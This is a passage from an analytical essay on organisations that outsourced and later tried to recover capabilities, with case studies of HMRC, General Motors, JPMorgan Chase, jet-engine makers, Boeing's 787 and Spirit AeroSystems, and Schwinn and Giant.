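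Design is harder still, because competitive bidding doesn't reveal a bad design. If a design calls for twice as many servers as the job needs, the lowest bidder will still supply twice as many. Limiting the supplier's profit margin doesn't help either. A 12 percent margin earns the supplier £12 million on a £100 million system but only £7.2 million on a simpler £60 million one, and would pass an audit in both cases.

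Some contracts make this incentive explicit. An account manager quoted in *Feeny & Willcocks*, a teaching page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, described a contract that paid EDS an agreed mark-up on all the equipment it bought for the client. EDS therefore earned less when it found cheaper equipment, until the two sides changed the terms. A contract manager could have confirmed that every mark-up was correct without learning whether the client needed the equipment.

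During the Aspire contract, HMRC and Capgemini changed the scope, schedule or budget of more than 80 percent of their projects after agreeing them. Some change is normal and can reduce risk, but each revision requires the client to judge whether the new plan is sensible and the new price fair. The National Audit Office thought the number of changes made it very difficult to hold the suppliers to account for their performance.

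HMRC gave up its bargaining rights partly because it had to find savings every year. Better technical staff might have accepted the same deals under that pressure, but they would have had a better idea of what those rights were worth.

### Taking the work back

In late 2014 HMRC planned to leave Aspire completely by June 2017 and bring up to 3,100 supplier staff in-house. Capgemini had agreed in principle, but the agreement was not binding. After another government department announced in February 2015 that it was extending its own IT contract, Capgemini demanded extensions too. It also argued that HMRC's plan to negotiate in stages was unsettling its staff and causing some to leave. Ministers approved the first stage that summer but told HMRC to come back with other options for the rest.

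HMRC settled for a slower exit. It planned to take over eight of the services run by Capgemini and Fujitsu, buy replacements for five and leave another five with the two suppliers until 2020. The first 228 staff and contractors moved in December 2015 to a new government-owned company, Revenue & Customs Digital Technology Services. HMRC chose a separate company partly so that it could offer private-sector pay without setting a precedent for the civil service. It needed these people because they knew its old systems, which also made them hard to replace and attractive to other employers.

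HMRC set aside up to £700 million for the programme, more than nine times what it had cost to replace EDS with Capgemini. The comparison is rough, since about a quarter of the £700 million was an allowance in case the estimates were too optimistic, and the money also covered buying back equipment. Still, moving from one large supplier to another had been far cheaper than breaking up the arrangement. HMRC expected to save about £200 million a year by 2020–21, around three quarters of it from removing or reducing suppliers' margins and overheads.

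When the National Audit Office described the plan in June 2016, these savings were still forecasts. HMRC had filled 18 of 20 senior IT posts with permanent staff, but its skills assessments showed that employees were, on average, not yet competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required. It was also hiring consultants to help it depend less on outside suppliers. HMRC had postponed until 2017–18 its decision on how to run its IT after 2020, partly because it expected to understand its existing systems better by then.

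## General Motors brings its IT back in-house

General Motors (GM), the American carmaker, began a larger reversal two years before HMRC did and completed most of the hiring by 2015. When it started, suppliers were doing nearly all of its computing, so GM is a good case for studying what a company needs to take a function back.

### From EDS to six suppliers

In 1984 GM bought EDS, the company that later ran the Inland Revenue's systems, for $2.5 billion, according to IT World Canada. EDS took over almost all of GM's computing. Because GM owned EDS, this became outsourcing only in 1996, when GM made EDS independent again and agreed to keep buying from it for ten years. CIO Insight's *GM Outsourcing Overhaul, 1 Year Later* (2007) put the agreement at $30.6 billion, starting at about $4 billion a year and falling below $2 billion by 2005.

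Ralph Szygenda, GM's chief information officer from 1996 to 2009, inherited that agreement. When it ended in 2006, he replaced it with a five-year programme worth $15 billion and awarded the first half to six suppliers. EDS still got the largest share, $3.8 billion. Szygenda told CIO Insight that he never wanted a supplier "to hold me hostage". He was worried about *lock-in*, where switching suppliers would cost so much that a customer stays with one it would otherwise leave. To make switching cheaper, he specified how all the suppliers should carry out 44 standard IT processes. GM then moved work between them without any system failures.

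Szygenda had made GM less dependent on EDS, but not on suppliers overall. In 2012 only about 1,500 of the 10,000 people handling GM's IT worked for GM, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM Aims to Absorb Most of Its IT Work*. Many of the others worked for Hewlett-Packard (HP), which had bought EDS in 2008.

### Why GM changed course

A crucial GM computer broke down in 2011. According to *General Motors wants to be the ‘$150 billion startup’* (Levin, 2013), chief executive Dan Akerson was appalled by the failure and shocked at how much responsibility GM had given to outside vendors. In February 2012 he hired Randy Mott, who had run IT at Walmart, Dell and HP. That July, Mott announced that GM's IT would go from 90 percent outsourced to 90 percent in-house in about three years.

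Mott's main complaint was delay. He said in InformationWeek's *General Motors Will Slash Outsourcing In IT Overhaul* that when a GM manager approved a project, "we start working on a contract, we don't start working on a project." He also said that three quarters of GM's IT people spent their time keeping existing systems running. Akerson made a more serious complaint in AP's *GM says supercomputers to keep recalls in check* (2013), saying that under outsourcing GM could not even monitor its own computer network. If he was right, GM had lost the ability both to do the work itself and to check its suppliers' work, though he was defending an expensive programme at the time.

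Cost was another reason. GM was paying suppliers about $3 billion a year, according to a Crain's Detroit article reposted by Friedman Real Estate. Akerson claimed that between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of GM's annual IT spending was waste (Zoia, 2013, *IT Push to Speed Product Development, GM’s Akerson Says*). The upper figure is hard to believe because it would be more than half of GM's total IT spending, even at Levin's highest estimate of $4.5 billion.

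These complaints explain why GM wanted to outsource less, but not why it chose 10 percent. Akerson told GM's board that he knew 90 percent was wrong, but not whether the right amount was 25 or 35 percent. The target probably came more from Mott, who had already carried out nearly the same plan at HP. He had cut its IT workforce from 19,000, half of them contractors, to fewer than 10,000, 90 percent of them employees.

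Other carmakers had outsourced less of their IT than GM. InformationWeek reported Mott's estimate that they outsourced about 30 percent, and Zoia was told that even the most aggressive outsourcers kept about 65 percent in-house. AP reported that competitors had about 30 percent in-house, but this appears to reverse Mott's estimate.

Everest Group (2012), a consultancy that advises on outsourcing, thought GM was giving up the benefits of outsourcing along with its problems. Other companies with similar problems had used fewer suppliers or narrowed the work they gave them. Everest also repeated speculation that GM was creating American jobs in an election year in return for its 2009 government bailout. Mott's record at HP makes the political explanation unnecessary, but the first objection is reasonable. GM's plan was unusual. Only 4 percent of the 513 technology professionals in InformationWeek's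 2011 survey said their companies planned to outsource less.

### How GM rebuilt the department

GM began by agreeing with HP in October 2012 that 3,000 HP employees who already worked on GM's systems would move to GM's payroll over the next six months. The companies' joint announcement (General Motors, 2012) described the agreement as "cost-neutral" without explaining the term. According to Fox Business' *GM to shift 3,000 Hewlett-Packard workers to its payroll*, GM also bought several HP software products and signed a multi-year contract with HP for project services, and some HP employees stayed at HP to work on GM's account.

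HP was less happy about people who left on their own. *HP Probes Employee Exodus to GM* (Hall, 2013) reports that after 18 employees in Austin resigned together and went to GM, HP asked a Texas court to let it question two of its former managers under oath.

Mott told Levin (2013) in *For GM, software is a savior* that GM's IT staff had grown from under 1,500 to 5,900 by June 2013. More than 2,500 came from HP, over half of the increase. The rest were experienced people from elsewhere and recent graduates of 40 universities. GM put most of its new developers in four centres, in Warren near Detroit, Austin, Roswell near Atlanta, and Chandler near Phoenix, each close to universities with large computing programmes. About a quarter of the first 500 employees at Chandler were recent graduates. In Automotive World's *GM*, a question-and-answer piece that GM issued when the Chandler building opened,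 Mott said the biggest surprise had been how easy it was to find and keep good people.

Meanwhile GM replaced 23 data centres, many of them run by suppliers, with two of its own in Michigan. Mott also wanted to retire at least 40 percent of GM's more than 4,000 software applications. Many did the same job for different regions, and he planned to replace them with common ones. Every project now needed a cost-benefit analysis that the business unit, the finance team and IT all accepted, and managers had to rank the projects they wanted.

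Doing all this at once increased the risk of disrupting GM's factories, but Mott insisted on it because he thought the parts depended on one another. If GM hired thousands of developers but kept its old data centres and duplicate applications, the new staff would spend their time on maintenance, just as the suppliers' staff had.

### What it cost and what GM got

GM did not publish the full cost. Mott said only that GM would spend much less than the $1.7 billion in capital that HP had spent on its own overhaul. AP reported that the two data centres cost $130 million and $100 million to build and that each needed another $158 million of equipment, which comes to $546 million. That total excludes the four development centres, recruitment, any payments for ending contracts early, and the salaries of thousands of new employees. GM expected to cover those salaries with the money it no longer paid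 to suppliers.

GM expanded its IT workforce from about 1,400 employees in 2012 to 10,000 by 2015, according to Ballentine's *GM lays off 325 workers in closure of Georgia tech center* (2025). Creative Collaboration's *GM CIO Randy Mott to retire; no successor named yet* (2021) reported that Mott had hired more than 8,000 people by 2017 and reduced GM's 23 data centres to two.

It is less clear when GM reached 90 percent, or whether it did. In May 2013 GM told AP that it wasn't sure how far it had got, but a month later Mott told Levin that the company had already reversed the old proportions. GM changed its applications more slowly than its staffing. Partway through the programme, InformationWeek's *GM's Randy Mott* reported that GM had retired only a few hundred applications.

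The evidence that GM's IT became faster or cheaper comes almost entirely from GM. When the Chandler building opened, Mott said GM was more than halfway to its goals, which included doubling the speed of project delivery and "tripling innovation". He did not explain how to measure innovation. GM also said that computer simulations were replacing some physical crash tests, saving about $350,000 per test, but did not say how many.

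Even if all these gains were real, insourcing may not have caused them. Suppliers can also run crash simulations, and Szygenda had expected his to merge data centres. GM began consolidating its data centres in the autumn of 2011, before it hired Mott. Mott's argument about contracts is more specific to insourcing, because employees can start a new project without first negotiating a price. GM has not published delivery times from before and after the change, which would test his argument.

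### The cuts that followed

After Mott retired in 2021, GM split his department into one group for internal systems and another for software it hoped to sell to customers. In February 2022 GM was still recruiting several hundred people for Chandler, according to City of Chandler's *GM to grow workforce at IT Innovation Center in Chandler, Arizona* (2022). Eighteen months later it announced it would close the computing centre there and cut 940 jobs. Most of them were in IT support, and employees at the other three centres took over the work, according to Newsday's *General Motors to close information technology center near Phoenix* (2023).

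In August 2024 GM cut about 1,000 software jobs. In October 2025 it announced the closure of the Roswell centre, the second of its four centres to go, and laid off 325 of the roughly 900 employees there. GM said it wanted to bring its technical teams together in fewer places, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *GM’s metro Atlanta tech center will close, costing 350 jobs. Here’s why* (2025).

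On 11 May 2026 GM began another round of 500 to 600 IT layoffs, which Bloomberg's *GM to Cut Hundreds of White Collar Workers in IT Overhaul* (2026) described as an attempt to save money and make room for people with other skills. The Indian Express' *General Motors lays off hundreds of IT workers* reported more than 600 layoffs, over 10 percent of the department. If both figures are right, the department had at most about 6,000 people before the cuts, well below the 10,000 it had in 2015. GM may have moved some of the others to different software teams, but it will not disclose how many IT employees it has now.

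GM was still hiring people who could build AI systems, manage data and work with cloud computing, although Quartz (2026) found only 82 open IT jobs on GM's website. Some laid-off workers said GM had encouraged programmers and data analysts to use AI in their work, according to American Machinist's *GM Cuts Hundreds of IT Jobs*. GM has not said that AI replaced the workers it laid off.

None of these reports say that GM gave the work back to outsourcing companies, though it has always relied on outside technology. While it was insourcing, it bought software from HP and kept buying from IBM and Teradata. General Motors' *GM Restructures Global IT to Drive Revenue Growth* (2021) shows that by then it was also using business software from SAP and Workday, a personnel and finance system that the supplier runs on its own cloud. In 2025 GM announced conversational AI, based on Google's Gemini, for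 its cars. With a service like Workday, the supplier again operates part of the system, but GM's own staff can still choose it, configure it and judge how well it works. They can do that only while GM keeps enough people who know how its systems fit together, and layoffs can remove those people just as outsourcing can.

### JPMorgan Chase and IBM

The American bank JPMorgan Chase reversed course much sooner. In December 2002 it signed a seven-year contract worth about $5 billion for IBM to run much of its computing, including data centres, help desks and networks. About 4,000 employees and contractors were to move to IBM. In September 2004 the bank cancelled the contract and said the workers would return, starting in January 2005. Austin Adams, the bank's chief information officer, said managing its own technology would be better for the company in the long run.

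In July 2004, between the signing and the cancellation, JPMorgan Chase merged with another large bank, Bank One. Adams came from Bank One, which had already taken its computing back from outside suppliers. The merged bank therefore had managers who preferred to run their own systems and had recent experience of doing so. It was also larger, which weakened the argument that only a specialist like IBM could run data centres on an efficient scale. Because of these changes, the cancellation doesn't prove that the contract had failed, though opponents of outsourcing could easily read it that way.

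The merger probably explains the timing better than any failure by IBM. Dissatisfaction with the service may have contributed, but the bank would have had good reason to reconsider the contract even if IBM had done everything it promised. The case is therefore weak evidence about the quality of outsourced work. It is more useful for showing how a company can reverse an outsourcing decision, because the bank took back people who had left less than two years earlier and still knew its systems.

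### Finding people who could do the work

GM had outsourced its IT for far longer than JPMorgan Chase, but the people who knew its systems still ran them every day as employees of its suppliers. To bring them back, GM had to become their employer, much as Capgemini had when the Inland Revenue moved EDS's staff there. GM also needed HP's cooperation. HP sold software and kept some of the work under the new agreement, whereas Capgemini demanded contract extensions before it would release HMRC's staff. Boeing had to buy most of a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, to bring back work it had once sold.

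GM also still had people who could direct the newcomers. Fred Killeen, who became chief information officer after Mott, had joined GM in 2001 and had been the IT department's chief technology officer since 2005, so he had worked under both the single contract with EDS and the six-supplier arrangement. Szygenda's standard processes may also have helped, since processes that can pass from one supplier to another are easier for the client to take over.

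Bryan Britz of Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, told AP that GM was large enough to build and keep a pool of talent, but that many organizations had failed to carry out such a plan. In Henderson's *IT insourcing earns GM praise, but no trend expected*, Toni Somers, a professor of information systems at Wayne State University, said large companies were better off running their own IT, while a small company with few IT staff had more reason to outsource some of it.

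GM's money and size would not have been enough to bring its IT back in-house if nobody had been doing this kind of work. GM could hire experienced programmers because HP and many other employers had kept employing them, and graduates because universities were training them for those jobs. A company that had handed the same work to AI agents would have no supplier's team of 3,000 to take over. It would have to find people elsewhere and teach them systems that perhaps nobody had worked on directly for years.

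## Boeing, the engine makers and knowledge of parts a firm no longer makes

GM could bring its IT back in-house because other employers had kept programmers in practice. A company can also try to retain the knowledge in-house while paying someone else to do the work. If Stephen Cohen was right in 1987 that a company can't control what it can't produce, this approach should fail. The makers of large jet engines are a good test because they buy important parts from suppliers but are responsible for the safety of the whole engine.

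### Why a firm might need to know more than it makes

Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) argued in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* that outsourcing the production of a part and outsourcing the knowledge of it are separate decisions. They argued that *systems integrators*, firms that specify the parts of a complex product, buy them and make them work together, need to know more than their own production requires.

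A desktop computer doesn't need a knowledgeable integrator. Its parts fit together through standard connections, so an assembler can replace one supplier's disk drive with another's without knowing how either works. Two things can disrupt this arrangement.

The technologies inside a product improve at different speeds. Laptop processors improved much faster than batteries, so laptops had ample computing power but would barely last an Atlantic flight on a charge. Neither supplier can rebalance the whole design, so the laptop maker has to understand both parts. Parts can also affect one another in ways that nobody predicted. A car can shake at high speed even when its body, chassis, engine and drive-train each meet their specifications.

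Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, combined these two conditions to work out how closely a firm should be tied to its suppliers.

| | Parts interact predictably | Parts interact unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies change slowly | Decoupled: the assembler buys standard parts on the market (desktop computers) | Loosely coupled (cars) |
| Technologies change fast | Loosely coupled (drug companies working with biotechnology firms) | Tightly coupled: one firm does most of the work or keeps exclusive suppliers (mobile phone networks) |

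In a loosely coupled network, suppliers work independently most of the time, but the integrator knows enough to coordinate them when the design has to change. Fujitsu's hard disk business worked this way. Like its competitors, Fujitsu relied on outside suppliers, but its laboratories kept studying the components and the drive as a whole. When a new type of magnetic head changed how the parts had to work together, Fujitsu coped better than the competitors that had given up this research.

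Knowledge also gives an integrator authority, because suppliers are more willing to follow a customer that can solve problems they can't. Brusoni and Prencipe reported that some integrators cut so many staff to save money that they could no longer define the problem they wanted suppliers to solve. Their suppliers then stopped assuming that these customers were competent.

Other scholars, including Ron Sanchez and Joseph Mahoney, were more optimistic about dividing the knowledge between firms. They thought that if engineers could fully specify how the parts connect, some firms could specialize in the overall design and others in the parts. Jet engine gearboxes looked like an ideal case.

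### Gearboxes and engine controls

In *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, Prencipe (2004) used 27 interviews and American patents from 1977 to 1996 to compare the three companies that held about 90 percent of the world market for large jet engines. He called them A, B and C to protect their identities.

An engine's external gearbox passes power to equipment such as pumps and generators. Gearbox technology had been stable for about twenty years, and specialist suppliers had taken over much of the design and manufacture. In the early 1990s, three engine makers, Companies A, B and C, developed far more powerful engines for the Boeing 777. Company B got its gearbox from a supplier within its own industrial group, and Company C used an ordinary contract. Company A worked more closely with its supplier, which invested in the engine and had its engineers work alongside Company A's.

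Company B's gearbox performed well, but the gearboxes in the other two new engines had trouble. In 1997 bearings in one engine seized because of poor lubrication, and Cathay Pacific and Dragonair had to ground their A330s. In the other, detectors found debris in the gearbox, and an airline suspended its long flights over the Atlantic.

According to Prencipe, Companies A and C ran into trouble because they had withdrawn from gearbox development, partly to cut costs, and had not invested in keeping the knowledge they needed to fit a gearbox to a new engine. The larger engines created problems that neither they nor their suppliers could handle alone. Company C's technical director told him, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" Company A's trouble is more surprising because its engineers sat with the supplier's, in the kind of close partnership that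 managers often recommend as a remedy. But Company A's engineers apparently no longer knew enough about gearboxes to contribute what the supplier lacked.

The patents support this only partly. Prencipe divided each company's share of the industry's gearbox patents by its share of all the industry's patents. A company with 30 percent of the gearbox patents but 20 percent of all patents would score 1.5, and a score below 1 means it specializes in gearboxes less than its competitors do. Company B's score rose in the second decade and Company C's fell below 1. Company A's was also below 1 but fairly stable, so the patents are weaker evidence that Company A had lost knowledge of gearboxes. Because there are only three companies to compare, much depends on whether the engineers were right about the causes.

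When digital electronics began to replace mechanical and hydraulic controls, Company C was buying the control systems that regulate its engines from independent suppliers. It was slower than its competitors to see how the technology was developing, and it had trouble fitting the new controls to its engines. It built up its own knowledge of digital electronics, set up long-term research partnerships with universities from 1990, and eventually caught up without buying a supplier or making controls itself.

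Company C never designed or manufactured the control system's components, yet it held patents on the system's behaviour, physical parts and overall architecture. Its engineers wrote the core software that governs the engine. For the software that checks signals and detects faults, they wrote only the requirements and left the rest to suppliers. They also did more of the development in some engine programmes than in others, to keep their skills.

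Cohen's warning therefore seems too strong. Company C could control a part it didn't produce, but its engineers had to keep designing, programming and testing. A few experts reading suppliers' reports would not have been enough. Such an engineering staff is a more expensive version of the retained organization that HMRC had needed to supervise its computing.

Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital*, challenged the history behind the 2001 study, in which Brusoni and colleagues linked looser ties between engine makers and control suppliers to the arrival of digital control in the early 1980s. Mukai objected that electronic controls had come in gradually, during the period Brusoni and colleagues had classed as mechanical and hydraulic. Engines and controls had also advanced at different times, with engines improving in the 1960s and 1970s, controls in the 1980s, and engines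 again in the 1990s. Mukai concluded that neither the relative speed of change nor the predictability of the parts' interactions explained why the ties had loosened when they did.

This is a serious objection to the explanation, but a weaker one to the advice. An engine maker that can't tell whether the next advance will come in engines or in controls has good reason to keep up with both. The gearbox failures don't depend on when digital control was introduced.

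### From drawings to specifications on the 787

The same line of research has covered whole aircraft. In *Exploring the Miracle*, Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe used patents to trace what companies knew about airframes and aircraft instruments. They concluded that the systems integrator needs the broadest knowledge. Meanwhile, Boeing was handing suppliers much more of the design and integration of its new airliner, the 787 Dreamliner.

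Boeing had traditionally designed parts itself and sent its suppliers detailed drawings. For the 787 it gave them less detailed specifications and asked them to produce their own drawings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. Suppliers were to deliver large, finished sections for Boeing to join near Seattle. The engineers' union calculated that 30 percent of the aircraft was foreign-made, compared with just over 5 percent of the 747.

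Boeing now had to judge its suppliers' designs, as HMRC had needed to do with its computing, rather than just measure parts against its own drawings. It also had to make sure that one supplier's decisions didn't cause problems for another.

*A Comparative Analysis of Supply Chain Management Practices by Boeing and Airbus* (Horng, 2007) described this arrangement before anyone knew how it would turn out. Horng surveyed and interviewed suppliers working on both the 787 and the Airbus A380. Boeing had given its main suppliers an unprecedented role, including detailed control of the *interfaces*, where one part or system meets another. The suppliers also shared the financial risk. Airbus relied heavily on suppliers too, but kept much tighter control of the interfaces. Keeping that control helps only if the company then manages the interfaces well. The A380 also had a long delay, largely because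 Airbus's German and French sites had used incompatible design software for the wiring.

The first 787 that Boeing showed the public, in July 2007, looked finished but was largely an empty shell, held together in places by temporary fasteners. Sections had arrived incomplete, so Boeing's assembly workers had to do jobs that the suppliers should have done. Some pieces didn't fit together, and shortages of critical parts held up the rest of the work. Mike Bair, who had run the programme, said that year that some suppliers had subcontracted their engineering, which left Boeing even further from the people doing the design.

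By early 2011 the aircraft was about three years late and billions of dollars over budget. Boeing had also spent about $1 billion in cash and credit in 2009 to take over a struggling fuselage plant from a supplier, Vought Aircraft Industries. Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, said the company had spent far more on recovering than it would have spent keeping the key technologies closer to home.

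### Hart-Smith's warning

L. J. Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer, had warned against this kind of outsourcing in February 2001. He had worked on airliners at Douglas Aircraft, which became part of Boeing through a merger in 1997. *Out-sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001), his paper for an internal technical conference, argued that a company that outsources work also outsources the profit on it.

His main example was the DC-10, which Douglas had outsourced extensively. He wrote that the suppliers made all the profits while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns. A supplier with a good contract has a guaranteed margin. If it runs into difficulty, the aircraft maker has to help, because one missing part can stop the production line. In serious cases, the aircraft maker may have to buy the supplier. Suppliers can also earn good money from spare parts for decades, since airlines need them urgently and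 often can't buy them elsewhere. Final assembly, which the aircraft maker keeps, is one of the least profitable parts of the business.

A higher profit margin on the work a company keeps may not make up for the work it outsources. Hart-Smith compared a 5 percent profit on a quarter of the work with a 15 percent profit on 2 percent of it. On an aircraft requiring $100 million of work, the company would earn $1.25 million in the first case and $300,000 in the second. He thought a company in the second position would never earn enough to develop a new aircraft.

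Hart-Smith also explained why managers might not notice. Outsourced work creates new tasks, such as writing fuller specifications, transporting parts and sending inspectors to suppliers. Accountants charged the cost of these tasks as overhead to the work that remained in-house. Suppose a company does ten jobs, each with $10 million of direct costs, and has $20 million of overhead. Each job appears to cost $12 million, so the company outsources five of them to a supplier that charges $11.5 million each. If the old overhead stays the same and supervising the supplier costs $5 million, the five remaining jobs now carry $25 million of overhead and appear to cost $15 million each. The total bill has risen from $120 million to $132.5 million, but judging by the cost per job, the company should outsource the rest.

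Hart-Smith was equally critical of *return on net assets*, which is profit divided by the value of a company's factories, equipment and other net assets. A company that earns $10 million on $100 million of assets has a return of 10 percent. If it sells half its assets and its profit falls to $7 million, its return rises to 14 percent, even though it is making less money. Albaugh later said that Boeing had not wanted to make the investment the 787 needed and had asked its partners to do so, which is close to what Hart-Smith feared.

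Hart-Smith thought outsourcing worked well when a specialist had better machines and enough customers to keep them busy, and he admired how Airbus concentrated particular parts at a few sites. He preferred precise parts from outside to imprecise ones from Boeing's own factories, because parts that don't fit make final assembly expensive. But he wanted Boeing to keep enough manufacturing for future engineers to learn from, since otherwise nobody would know how to write the specifications.

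His paper explains the mechanisms better than it supports them with numbers. He gave no accounts for the DC-10. That aircraft also had to compete with Lockheed's very similar TriStar, so Douglas might have struggled to make money however it had divided the work. He did correctly predict that aircraft makers would have to rescue and buy failing suppliers, as Boeing did with Vought's plant. It is less clear that the 787's suppliers took the profits, since at least one of them, Vought, had to sell its part of the programme.

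### What the delay can and can't prove

Apart from the outsourcing, the 787 was also unusual because Boeing was building much of its structure from carbon-fibre composites instead of aluminium, on an ambitious schedule. A two-month machinists' strike in 2008 contributed to the three-year delay, but accounts for little of it.

If Boeing promised the aircraft sooner than anyone could have built it, some of the three-year delay reflects bad forecasting. But an optimistic schedule doesn't by itself explain why parts failed to fit, or why Boeing paid $1 billion for a supplier's factory.

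The effects of new materials and weak supplier selection are harder to separate from those of outsourcing. Albaugh said that Boeing had given work to companies with no real experience of the technology and then failed to supervise them properly. An analysis by Airbus claimed that at least one major supplier had no engineering department when it won its contract. Airbus is Boeing's rival, but its claim is consistent with Albaugh's account. The suppliers might have coped if they had been more experienced, or if they had been making familiar aluminium parts to Boeing's drawings. Because Boeing combined unfamiliar technology, inexperienced suppliers and light supervision, we can't tell from this one programme how much each contributed.

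Contract incentives may have made the delays worse. If suppliers recover their investment only as Boeing delivers aircraft, a supplier gains little by finishing early while another is late. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing suppliers on different contract terms, which is easier in studies of many contracts than in the history of one aircraft.

Boeing may have had much of the knowledge it needed to supervise the 787's suppliers and not used it. That explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the view that Boeing had lost the knowledge. Hart-Smith was still on its staff in 2001, the engineers' union had been raising similar questions for years, and Boeing did eventually get the aircraft into service. Albaugh's criticisms also call for some caution, since he had taken over the airliner business only in 2009 and was largely describing his predecessors'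 decisions. The jet-engine gearboxes are better evidence of lost knowledge than the 787, which better illustrates what happens when managers assume that outsourcing will reduce the need for supervision.

Albaugh concluded that Boeing had to know how to make every major system on the aircraft better than its suppliers did. Brusoni and his colleagues thought an integrator needed only enough knowledge to specify, test and combine parts. If Boeing met Albaugh's standard, it would have little reason to hire suppliers.

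### Airbus takes back its flight-control computers

Airbus was more selective about what it brought back in-house. Beaugency, Sakinç and Talbot (2015), in *Outsourcing of strategic resources and capabilities*, used patents, financial data and interviews to compare how Airbus and Boeing handled flight-control computers, which turn the pilot's movements into instructions for the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus gradually began developing and producing these computers itself again, starting with the A340 and continuing with the A350. Boeing outsourced more of this work for the 787 than it had for the 777.

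The computers are a good candidate for keeping in-house. A failure can be catastrophic, and fewer than ten companies in the world can design and produce such a system. The electronics also change quickly, for reasons aircraft makers can't control. Aerospace and defence companies buy only about 7 percent of the world's semiconductors, so chip makers no longer design components for them. Someone has to work out how to use chips meant for other products in a system that must meet aviation's strictest safety standard. This is the problem of uneven change that Brusoni and his colleagues described.

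Beaugency and colleagues thought that Boeing outsourced the work anyway because it was under more pressure than Airbus to raise its short-term returns and share price. Hart-Smith's complaint about return on net assets partly supports this. But they explain why Boeing and Airbus chose differently, without showing which ended up with better flight controls, and the 787's best-known problems were in its structure. Airbus also continued to outsource other critical work, including structures and engine controls. It could rebuild its expertise in one system gradually, over several aircraft programmes, without making everything itself.

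### Selling and buying back the Wichita plant

In 2005, while suppliers were working on the 787, Boeing sold its factory in Wichita, Kansas, to the investment firm Onex. The factory became the core of a new company, Spirit AeroSystems. Hart-Smith had used Wichita as an example of how to divide work well. The factory used to send 737 fuselages to Seattle in three sections, which never lined up properly. When Boeing introduced a new generation of 737s, it redesigned the joints and had Wichita assemble the whole fuselage before shipping it. After the sale, the people who had learned to do this worked for a supplier.

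The arrangement lasted twenty years, and Spirit also won work from Airbus. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Spirit had built the fuselage, and some of its rivets needed repair when it reached Boeing. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for the repair and closed it without the bolts that should have held it in place. Both companies had made mistakes, but the one that appears to have caused the blowout happened at Boeing. Buying Spirit could make such repairs easier to coordinate, but it would not by itself make Boeing's factory workers more careful.

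Boeing completed the purchase on 8 December 2025. It paid $4.7 billion, or $8.3 billion including Spirit's debt, according to Knobbe Martens, an American law firm. Boeing (2025) said it was taking over all of Spirit's commercial work on Boeing aircraft, including 737 fuselages and large structures for the 767, 777 and 787. About 15,000 people at five sites joined Boeing. Spirit had also been Boeing's largest supplier of spare parts, the business that Hart-Smith had thought too profitable to give away.

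The price Boeing paid for Spirit does not measure what the 2005 sale cost it, because Boeing had received money for the plant and Spirit had since grown into a different company. Spirit's work for Airbus also complicated the purchase. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, was concerned that Boeing could withhold parts from Airbus, its main rival, or make them worse. It required Boeing to give up the operations that supplied Airbus, along with the staff and intellectual property they needed. Most of these operations went to Airbus. Spirit's defence business became a separately run subsidiary so that it could keep supplying Boeing's competitors.

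## Schwinn, Giant and suppliers that became competitors

Spirit built whole fuselages for Boeing for twenty years and never tried to sell an airliner of its own. A supplier that makes complete bicycles is much closer to having a product it can sell. In the 1980s Schwinn, the Chicago company that had long dominated the American bicycle market, moved most of its production to a Taiwanese supplier called Giant, and within a few years the two companies were competing to sell bicycles through the same shops.

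### How production moved to Taiwan

King Liu founded Giant in 1972, and it made cheap bicycles for foreign brands. Schwinn already imported some bicycles from Japan, and it turned to Giant after workers at its old Chicago plant went on strike in 1980. According to Upham's *Innovation and the Interrelatedness of Core Competencies*, Schwinn sent its best engineers and most sophisticated machinery to Taiwan in 1981 to teach Giant's workers to make high-quality bicycles. Upham puts Giant's output for Schwinn at 700,000 bicycles a year by 1984, though some accounts put Schwinn's total sales at the time nearer 500,000.

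Schwinn had a strong financial reason to outsource production. Richard Schwinn, a member of the founding family, said in The Seattle Times' *Schwinn's hard bump in the road* (2004) that the parts alone for an American-made Schwinn Varsity might have cost $70. A Taiwanese firm could deliver the whole bicycle for the same amount. Schwinn closed its Chicago plant in 1983.

By the mid-1980s Giant was making more than two thirds of Schwinn's bicycles, and Schwinn was placing about three quarters of Giant's orders. Schwinn tried and failed to buy a minority share in Giant. In 1987 it signed a contract with another supplier, China Bicycle Company, though Upham dates the partial break with Giant to 1985. Giant had to replace its largest customer. It started selling its own brand in Europe and then, in 1987, in the United States, where it routinely offered bicycles identical to Schwinn's for 15 percent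 less.

Losing Schwinn's orders probably sped up Giant's work on its own brand, but Giant had considered one before then. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's cycling 'missionary', Giant founder King Liu, dies at 91* dates Giant's own label to 1981, the year Schwinn's engineers arrived.

Schwinn could not easily leave Giant, which still supplied 80 percent of its bicycles in 1988, by Upham's figures. Jay Townley, an executive at Schwinn and later at Giant's American arm, said that China Bicycle Company never gave Schwinn the cheaper production it wanted. Schwinn filed for bankruptcy in October 1992.

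### Schwinn's hold on its dealers

Schwinn had spent decades building a network of small shops whose owners knew bicycles and promoted the brand. A newcomer would normally have needed years to win over enough of them. Upham argues that Schwinn, which had seen its factories only as a cost, weakened its hold on these shops when it gave up manufacturing.

In the 1960s a bicycle company commonly brought out a few new models a year. By the late 1980s competitive companies were bringing out that many every few months, and shops wanted the latest small improvements because they helped sell expensive stock. Many of these improvements, such as a slightly lighter frame or better-aligned gears, came from people working on the factory floor. If riders complained that a frame flexed when they braked, a company that made its own frames could try a different tube or weld. Schwinn would have had to take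 the complaint to Giant, which could then use the solution in its own bicycles.

Giant also benefited from scale. Suppose a factory costs $10 million a year to run before it makes anything, and each bicycle costs another $80 in materials and labour. A newcomer that sells 20,000 bicycles a year has to recover $580 on each. A supplier already making 980,000 for other brands can add the same 20,000 at an average cost of $90. Giant could therefore win dealers slowly without years of losses, because orders from the brands it supplied kept its factories busy.

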